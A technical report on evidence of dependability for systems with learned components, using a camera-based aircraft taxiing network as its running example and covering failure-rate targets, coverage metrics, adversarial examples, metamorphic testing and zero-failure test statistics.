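# Evidence of dependability for systems with learned components: testing, designed experiments, formal verification and run-time monitoring

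## What has to be shown about a system with learned parts, and how strongly

A learning-enabled system is one whose behaviour depends on at least one learned component, a part that engineers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The learned component is usually a neural network, a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and some experimental aircraft rely on learned components, mostly to interpret data from cameras and other sensors.

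When a system's failure could injure people, those who build or approve it need reasons to believe that it will fail rarely enough. Engineers call the work of producing and justifying those reasons assurance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish assurance from the much larger effort to make AI more reliable. They welcome that effort, but assurance requires a justified claim that the system's failure rate will stay below a stated bound, which improving the system does not by itself provide.

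### An aircraft that taxies by camera

The running example in the rest of this report is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway without a pilot steering. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, in metres. The heading error is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the centreline. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into steering commands, the aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

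The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and has more than two million adjustable parameters. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a 24-layer version against two requirements that their industrial partner based on taxiway dimensions: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The 8-metre limit is illustrative. Boeing's main requirement in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) was 1.5 metres, and 8 metres appears there only as the largest offset from which a test could start. An operator would have to derive its own limit from its aircraft and pavement.

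The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied had average errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 test images. These averages are well below the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, but they don't show how the errors are distributed. When the researchers sorted headings into three classes (roughly straight, and turned to either side), the network misclassified as straight 744 (38 per cent) of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft was turned to one particular side. Whether such mistakes take the aircraft off the taxiway depends on the controller, on how quickly the aircraft responds, and on whether the network repeats the mistake on the next image.

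### Failures, faults and errors

Dependability terminology distinguishes failures, faults and errors. Bloomfield and Rushby use "failure" to mean a departure of the system from its specified or expected behaviour, such as the aircraft being 9 metres from the centreline. A fault is the cause of a failure, and may be a broken part or an oversight in design, such as a training set with no wet runways. An error is an incorrect value inside the system, such as an estimate of 1 metre when the true offset is 5. The system may correct an error before it causes a failure, for instance because the next ten estimates are good.

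Other communities use the same words differently. Aviation regulators reserve "error" for human mistakes in design, operation or maintenance, while machine-learning researchers use "error rate" for the share of a network's outputs that are wrong. Because safety targets are set for failures rather than errors, relating a network's error rate to a safety target takes an argument about the whole loop.

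Dependability means failing rarely enough. It covers safety, reliability and availability. Availability is included because an aircraft that brakes at every shadow is safe but can't do its job. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of harm, where risk combines the severity of the harm with how often it occurs. For the taxiing aircraft, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats a violation of the allowed sideways offset as the hazard and departure from the side of the runway as the event to prevent. The causes it lists include a controller malfunction and centreline markings that are obscured or invisible. Problems with the markings can arise even when every part of the aircraft is working.

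Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, while validation checks that the system suits its purpose. Showing that the aircraft stays within 8 metres is verification, and showing that 8 metres keeps the wheels on the pavement at a particular airport is validation.

Both depend on where and when the aircraft will taxi. The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For automated cars, the European Union's approval rules require the vehicle to recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, road markings, type of road and geographical area. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in real use. Two airports may share a domain that includes dusk, but if most taxiing at one of them happens at dusk, the same aircraft can have a different failure rate at each.

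The assurance case brings all of this together in one document. It is a structured argument that breaks a top-level claim about the system into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

### How rare is rare enough

In civil aviation, what has to be shown depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, classifies "failure conditions" by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

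| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

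The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related causes. Analysing every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Two of the three inputs were round guesses. The FAA keeps the result because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record in service.

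Bloomfield and Rushby derive the same number from the wording of the rules. The rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, and one failure in the total flight time is a rate of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The number comes with two conditions that matter for learned components. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the number on paper is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. An aircraft in which one network's wrong output could by itself cause a catastrophe would therefore be hard to approve, even if the network had an excellent record. Hazard analysis determines which row of the table the taxiing aircraft belongs in, because rolling slowly onto grass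 and veering into a fuelled aircraft are different failure conditions with different ceilings.

For self-driving cars, the usual figure is about one death per ten million hours, and it has two sources. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the US rate of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles and ask for a tenfold improvement, to one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in 33 million hours, or 3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. The European Union's rules give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure therefore represents roughly the present level of risk in the European rules, but a large improvement on a worse level in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation.

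Neither is a fixed limit. According to guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, the figure is an example, manufacturers may justify another metric, and the accident data behind it do not reflect how well competent and careful drivers perform. The public may tolerate even less risk. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the existing toll, would be a disaster. On that view, driverless cars should be a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would match or exceed the aircraft figure.

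At the other end, about one failure in a thousand (10⁻³) is tolerable for some uses. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance at this level weak, at 10⁻⁶ modest, and at 10⁻⁹ strong. Sources use different units (per hour, per mile, per demand on the system), so a claim needs to state its unit as well as its number.

### Why the target determines which evidence can suffice

If the failure rate to be shown is one in a thousand, a developer can hope to measure it directly by running the system many times. Even this is difficult, because the tests have to be a random sample from an accurate operational profile, the set-up has to reproduce the real surroundings, and the test oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome was right) has to be correct. Conditions in future use also have to resemble those in the tests.

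A failure rate of one in a billion per hour is too low to measure directly. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that doing so would take around 115,000 years of operation. The FAA adds that, for systems that are complex or tightly connected to others, engineers may be unable to determine all the states that an exhaustive test would have to cover.

The mix of evidence therefore depends on the claim. For a modest target, most of the evidence comes from tests and operating experience, with some analysis to support their assumptions. For a stricter target, most of it comes from analysis of the design, and testing checks the assumptions behind that analysis. If the design is too hard to analyse, the remaining option is an architecture that surrounds the doubtful part with other parts that detect its errors and limit their effects. A developer who collects evidence before deciding what it must support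 may find that a year of flawless test runs supports a different claim from the one needed.

### How conventional software earns confidence

Regulators certify flight-control software against the strictest row, and the safety record supports their judgment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets equivalent to flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, a level of safety that nobody established by testing alone.

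Engineers start with a hazard analysis and derive written requirements from it, which state what must be true of the aircraft and its surroundings. They refine these into specifications for each component, and the specifications into code. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a short NASA paper by Goodloe, gives the form of a functional specification. If condition ψ holds before the program runs, the program will finish in a state where condition φ holds. Once φ is written down, engineers know what counts as wrong behaviour, so they can test whether the program satisfies φ, prove that it does, or check φ during operation. Goodloe calls such a specification "actionable". Engineers must be able to trace the result of every refinement step back to the original requirements and safety analyses.

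Bloomfield and Rushby describe three verification tasks, taken from proposals for US aircraft certification. *Intent* means showing that the specifications capture the requirements. *Correctness* means showing that the code meets the specifications. *Innocuity* means showing that any code the requirements don't call for, such as the unused part of a mathematical library installed for two functions, does no harm.

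People who understand the design, and have checked every part of it against a stated purpose, can be confident that it contains few faults or none, and a system with few faults will seldom fail. Testing then has to establish much less, because it starts from that confidence. The confidence remains a judgement, since following the process does not measure the number of faults left. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the step from confidence to a failure probability as needing its own justification.

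### What goes missing when data replace the specification

Much of this still applies to the taxiing aircraft. The 8-metre requirement is written down, and anyone with a surveying instrument can check it. Engineers can specify and trace the controller in the ordinary way. They can also show that the onboard computer reproduces the trained network's calculations exactly.

The gap is in the middle, at the specification of the network. A specification might say that for every picture of a taxiway taken from the wing at offset *d*, the output shall be within one metre of *d*. This is precise about the outputs but not the inputs, because nobody can define which of the possible settings of 216,000 pixel values are pictures of a taxiway. Goodloe raises the same problem with birds, asking what a specification of a hummingbird would be, given gigabytes of photographs.

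In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete, since no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between training examples should produce an output between theirs. Neural networks can violate this assumption badly. In one well-known demonstration, a network labeled a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a change too slight for a person to notice.

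Examples also specify things that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. No engineer would have included snow in a written requirement for recognising bears, but the system learned the association from the photographs. A taxiing network could similarly come to depend on the shadow of a hangar beside one runway.

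The lack of a component specification undermines all three verification tasks. Intent cannot be checked because there is no document to compare with the requirements. Checking correctness shows only that the computer runs the network as trained, which is also true of a bad network. To check innocuity, engineers must find the parts that no requirement called for, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Developers therefore have no basis for inferring few faults from an understanding of the component. They must rely on testing, which is weakest when no other information supports it.

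The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards allow for critical subsystems. They consider the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is the share of pictures labelled wrongly and the second is a rate of system failures in operation, and a controller that receives many estimates can tolerate a bad one. But an error rate a hundred times lower would still be half a million times higher than 10⁻⁹, and bad estimates tend to come in runs because glare that spoils one picture often spoils the next.

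Learning itself is not always the obstacle. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers already know how to build conventionally, and for which they can write down what a replacement network must do. Goodloe suggests concentrating on such systems. This is sound advice, but it leaves out perception, the task for which most developers want a learned component.

There are two broad responses for perception. The National Academies propose engineering the data as carefully as engineers once wrote requirements. Developers would divide the operational domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, along with the variation its data must show. A separate team would gather the data for verification. The National Academies concede that this approach assumes the data vary in every way that will matter, which cannot be checked before the system enters service.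 Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure conventionally. However, checking an aircraft's position, for example, requires some independent knowledge of that position, and in many systems the only source is another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that practical systems will need some of both approaches. Developers can rely less on the data alone as the target becomes stricter.

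### Where the evidence can come from

Testing runs the network or the whole aircraft under chosen or randomly drawn conditions. Enough runs without a failure support a bound on the failure rate. Designed experiments vary several conditions together, such as sun angle, cloud and runway wear, to find the combinations that degrade performance. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. A run-time monitor checks the system, its inputs or its surroundings during operation and passes control to a simpler fallback, such as braking, after an alarm.

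## Why every input cannot be tested, and what coverage measures do instead

Testing every possible input would settle whether a component behaves correctly, and engineers can do this for a small component. Four 8-bit inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255, have 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, running them all takes about 72 minutes. If the test oracle is right, engineers then need no argument about untested inputs.

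The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 1,000 values each have 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at the same speed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, consists of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are about 10 to the power 362,500 possible images. For TaxiNet's larger picture, the exponent is about 520,000. A computer a million times faster would reduce the exponent of the testing time by only 6 in either case.

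Shrinking the image still leaves too many possible inputs to test. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) worked with TinyTaxiNet, a small relative of TaxiNet whose input is only 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, about 10³⁰⁸ images are possible. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a wing would produce, but there are still far too many real views to photograph.

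Testing behaviour over time multiplies the number of cases again. The aircraft's position depends on every earlier steering command, so each test of the whole loop needs a sequence of pictures. With N possible inputs at each step, there are N^T sequences of T steps. The component that took 72 minutes to test on all single readings would take about 585,000 years to test on all pairs of successive readings.

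### The argument that a grid of tests is enough

Engineers seldom test every possible input value. If a wing's lift is as predicted at angles of 4 and 5 degrees, they don't usually worry about 4.5, because aerodynamics gives them reason to expect a gradual change in between. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a system with many states can be tested comprehensively only if testers can interpolate in this way. The department's test office adds that machine learning has no underlying theory to justify interpolation, and that small changes in input often change the output chaotically.

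The condition has a precise form. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x. The argument needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for every pair of inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

If the true answer also changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the error at every tested point is at most e, then the error at an untested input within distance r of a tested one is at most e + (L + M)r.

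Suppose TaxiNet's estimate of sideways offset must be within 1 metre of the truth, and the worst tested error is 0.5 metres. If the estimate changes by at most 2 metres for each metre the aircraft moves sideways, so that L is 2 and M is 1, every position must lie within a sixth of a metre of a tested one. A strip 16 metres wide then needs 48 pictures, one every third of a metre.

That covers a single line across the taxiway, with the heading, sun, weather and pavement fixed. With 48 points on each of six axes, the grid has about 12 billion points, and a simulator drawing 100 pictures a second would take nearly four years to cover it. A grid over the pixels themselves is infeasible, because even if each of TinyTaxiNet's 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 3.4 × 10³⁸ pictures.

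Besides the number of dimensions, a second difficulty is that the constant L has to hold everywhere, including between the test points, and tests can only show that L is at least some value. If the output jumps and returns between two neighbouring test points, both tests pass. An upper limit on L has to come from mathematical analysis of the network, which is one form of proof over whole regions of inputs.

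### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The school bus classified as an ostrich was one. Projected gradient descent, a common method for finding them, searches for the change to a picture that most increases the network's loss (the measure of error used in training) without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

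Such searches usually succeed against networks that do well on ordinary tests. One of the digit-recognition networks that Usman and colleagues trained was right on 97.87 per cent of normal test images but only 28.37 per cent of images altered by a simpler, one-step attack. The National Academies found in 2025 that researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to these attacks. Models that process text are vulnerable too. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model judging whether two questions mean the same. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

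The grid argument therefore fails, at least for networks of this kind. The failures are closer to inputs that passed than any practical grid spacing, so a pass at one point does not show that nearby inputs would also pass.

The implications of adversarial examples for a failure rate are less clear. Rain and glare alter images, but not in ways chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, and random changes of the same size as adversarial ones are mostly harmless. A network could have an adversarial example close to every test image and still fail rarely in service, unless somebody puts misleading stickers or paint where the camera can see them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, warn against testing only with attacks. They argue that, for ordinary function, correct behaviour on normal and borderline inputs matters at least as much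 as resistance to attack, and that no attack method generates all of the difficult inputs.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Conventional software also has too many possible inputs to test, so testers use the source code to decide which cases matter. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every decision both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), widely used for high-integrity software, also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the aircraft is fast and off the centreline", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

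These measures work up to a point because a fault in conventional code is in particular statements. A test cannot reveal the fault if it never executes those statements, so low coverage means there is a definite gap in the testing.

A neural network's code is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single picture executes nearly all of it. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten randomly chosen inputs reached 100 per cent code coverage on the networks they tested. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage, since the weights are data that the code reads.

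They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. For a test suite T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one test in T) ÷ (all neurons).

The same ten inputs gave neuron coverage below 34 per cent, which Pei and colleagues took as evidence that the new measure was much better. Full neuron coverage is certainly harder to reach, but that does not establish whether there are undetected faults involving the inactive neurons, a question that took several years of experiments to answer.

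Other researchers soon added finer measures. The table gives Usman and colleagues' results for TinyTaxiNet on its standard test set of 7,386 images.

| Measure | What a test must do to reach a target | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Activate the neuron | 67.65% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | Land in one tenth of the neuron's range in training | 62.35% |
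| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | Land in one thousandth of that range | 43.54% |
| Boundary coverage | Push the neuron above or below that range | 2.01% |
| MC/DC for networks, strictest variant | Flip one neuron's sign, and through it a neuron in the next layer | 27.60% |

About a third of the neurons stayed inactive on every image. Usman and colleagues suggest that the simulated test images may not have exercised the network enough. But for another network, they note that a neuron no test activates may be unnecessary. The percentage of inactive neurons therefore doesn't show whether tests are missing.

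The analogy with code coverage is also weaker than it looks. They point out that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that behaviour differs because the neurons' values differ. In one of their trials, 800 images of a single digit brought neuron coverage at threshold 0 to 100 per cent, with no images of the other nine digits.

### Experiments on whether coverage finds faults

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tried neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards more even activation, so that the attacks also raised coverage. They used these attacks to build 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera pictures. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success in only 2 of 64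 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative).

In the experiment, only successful attacks counted as defects, and attack algorithms generated the test suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against using neuron coverage as the objective. Finding out whether an existing set of photographs is any good requires a different experiment.

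*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment on unaltered images. Because a hundred wrong answers may have a single cause, the researchers grouped misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. Average accuracy on that group's held-out images rose from zero to 67 per cent for one network and 69 per cent for the other, compared with 28 and 30 per cent on the other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect separate causes, though imperfectly.

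They then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes and compared coverage with the number of faults found. For four of the networks, neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in 2 of 20 comparisons. A measure of how varied the images were, which did not use the internals of the network under test, did better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. These correlations are still weak, since this kind of variety accounts for roughly 6 to 15 per cent of the differences in rank between test sets.

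*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) counts 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025. The results are mostly discouraging. Direct attack methods found more errors than coverage-guided generators, and coverage correlated weakly with robustness and fairness. Surprise coverage, which measures how far a test's activations lie from those seen in training, had the best results. It rose with the share of error-revealing inputs in one study where neuron coverage did not, but it responded poorly to the variety of classes in a test set.

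Neural coverage, a newer measure, replaces thresholds with the variances and correlations of the activations in each layer. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan and colleagues (2021) reported that it had a strong positive correlation with a test suite's ability to reveal faults. Kim and colleagues dispute whether it is a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests at +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so it gives no point at which to stop testing.

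Kim and colleagues also question Yuan and colleagues' assumption that slightly perturbed images which the network still classifies correctly make a weak test set. They planted faults to produce 101 defective versions of a network. The perturbed images exposed 46 of these, and the original test set exposed 44. The difference is tiny, but it contradicts the assumed ranking.

Ren and colleagues studied the same question in language models, with a control that many earlier experiments lacked. They started with 5,000 texts that the models handled correctly, then added either adversarial versions or, as the control, versions with harmless noise. In the models that generate text word by word, boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with the adversarial texts and by 0.216 with the harmless ones. Across all measures, erroneous inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than noise did, so almost the whole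 increase came from the texts being new rather than erroneous. The measures did track variety reasonably well, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations on one test of variety and 30 of 33 on another.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a further objection, that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. Refining the formula would not remove this problem. If TaxiNet's training data included no wet taxiways, the network may have no neurons that respond to reflections in standing water, and a test set without wet taxiways can then score 100 per cent. This kind of coverage takes little effort to measure and is useful as a prompt to look for missing variety, but it doesn't support a claim that few faults remain.

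### Judging outputs without knowing the right answer

Every test also needs an oracle, a source of correct answers to check the output against. When TaxiNet is tested in a simulator, the program that draws the picture already has the aircraft's true position. Photographs from a real taxiway need separate position measurements. For questions such as whether a shape is a pedestrian, people have to label the images, which is slow and expensive. This shortage of affordable, trustworthy answers is called the oracle problem.

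Pei and colleagues ran several similarly trained networks on the same input and treated disagreement as a sign of error. The method takes little effort, but it misses every mistake that the networks share, and networks trained on similar data are likely to share many.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each input. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for a number x and for π − x. For TaxiNet, a tester might darken a picture x slightly to produce T(x), and require that |f(T(x)) − f(x)| stay below a tolerance. In the simulator, moving the aircraft one metre to the right should change the estimated offset by one metre. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that apply this kind of testing to road driving. DeepTest applies geometric changes to camera pictures and checks the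 predicted steering angle, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow.

Each relation is a claim about the world that may be false. Mirroring a picture should reverse the sign of the offset only if the camera is on the aircraft's centreline. TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing, so a mirrored picture shows the view from the left wing, and a correct network could fail the test. Darkening a picture too much can also hide the runway centreline. Guo and colleagues review studies which found that automatic generators often produce pictures whose original label is no longer correct, so some of the reported errors are faults in the test.

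A network can also pass metamorphic tests and still be wrong. One that always outputs zero passes the darkening test. One whose estimates are always two metres too high passes both the darkening test and the one-metre test, but would steer the aircraft two metres off the line. Metamorphic tests are good at exposing inconsistent estimates, but catching a consistent error also requires comparing some estimates with measured positions.

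### Tests for shortcuts

A network can also give correct answers for the wrong reason, as the bear detector did by relying on snow. An ordinary test set won't expose this, because its photographs also show bears in snow. Guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Verification of the learned model*, requires test data to be separate from the data used in learning. This separation is necessary, but separate sets of photographs from the same source can still contain the same misleading pattern.

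A tester can break the pattern deliberately by cutting the bears out of their pictures and placing them on grass, putting the dogs on snow, and comparing accuracy before and after. Cutting and pasting leaves visible edges that could confuse the network by themselves, so as a control the tester also moves some bears onto a different snowy background. If accuracy holds there but collapses on grass, the network was relying on the snow to identify bears.

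A tester who suspects that TaxiNet relies on a hangar's shadow can remove the shadow from the pictures, which should leave the estimates unchanged. A harsher test is to paint out the centreline and leave the shadow. If the network still estimates the aircraft's offset accurately, it must be using something other than the centreline. Relying on the pavement edge may be acceptable, since it is a sensible cue at most airports, but relying on one hangar's shadow is a defect. All of these tests require someone to think of the shortcut first.

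### What a passed suite supports

A passing test suite shows that the system gave acceptable outputs on the tested inputs, as judged by the test oracle. Concluding the same about other inputs requires a further argument, which a coverage percentage does not provide.

The way testers chose the inputs also limits what they can conclude. If a generator searches for pictures that cause failures, the system might fail on 300 of 10,000. The failure rate in service could be far lower than 3 per cent, because the search favoured failures, or higher, if the generator produced no pictures of dusk. Each valid failure still disproves a claim that the system always behaves correctly.

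A clean test run after failures have been repaired is also weaker evidence than it looks. In experiments that Guo and colleagues summarise, networks retrained on the failures found by one test generator still had the errors found by another.

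## How many failure-free tests support a claimed failure rate

Tests drawn at random from the conditions of real use can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but a test generator that searches for failures can't give a rate. For the taxiing aircraft, one random test could be a complete run from the gate to the runway, which fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline.

### The zero-failure bound

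Let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A long unbroken sequence of passes is unlikely when p is high, so the tester looks for the value of p at which n passes would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. So n ≈ 3/p, and after n tests without a failure the tester has 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

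A claim of at most one failure in a thousand runs requires 2,995 runs without a failure. At ten minutes a run, one aircraft could complete them in three weeks of continuous taxiing. A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, which would take a thousand aircraft 340 years of continuous taxiing. Bloomfield and Rushby give 115,000 years for the same target, but that corresponds to one billion hours, which by this formula supports only 63 per cent confidence.

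Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" here means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular aircraft is good enough. If twenty manufacturers each test a system that fails once in a thousand runs, on average one of them will complete 2,995 runs without a failure.

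### After one failure

Suppose one of the 2,995 runs fails. The tester now needs the value of p at which seeing one failure or none would have a probability of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4.74/p.

One failure raises the bound from one in a thousand to about one in 630. To support the original claim, the tester then needs about 4,740 runs in total, with no further failures. That total rises to about 6,300 runs if there are two failures and about 7,750 if there are three.

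The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740 runs gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in a thousand runs would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

In practice, engineers seldom continue the test count after a failure. They find the cause and change something, so the runs before the change were tests of a different system.

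### The 2016 mileage figures

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on whether manufacturers could demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone. For every 100 million miles driven in the US in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support three kinds of claim about each of these rates.

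| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

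The figure of 275 million comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The mileage in the second row is much larger because estimating a rate requires events to count. The relative uncertainty in a count of x events is about 1.96/√x, so a precision of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. For an improvement of 5 per cent instead of 20, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles.

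Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and more than 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's entire test fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by driving before selling the cars, at least for deaths and injuries.

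### What Waymo's record settles

Google's project became Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or empty. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but the company drove those miles in commercial service rather than in testing beforehand.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

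| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

For injuries of any severity, the benchmark implies about 1,020 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The serious-injury row is based on very few crashes, about 3 where the benchmark implies 58. Even so, the 95 per cent upper bound for three events in 271.3 million miles is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 per million miles, which is a seventh of the human rate.

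The two columns may not measure the same thing. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that US law requires it to file, and those of human drivers from police records. It uses human data from the counties where it operates and weights them by how much it drives in each part of a city, because crash rates differ widely between districts. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any severity. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. But Waymo records one of its own crashes as "unknown" for serious injury if it can't get the police report in time. The method also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

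Another objection is that Waymo's injury rate may be lower partly because its cars often drive with nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from California's data for the third quarter of 2026 that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag rate is lower by the same 82 per cent. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it leaves some doubt about the exact size of the injury figure.

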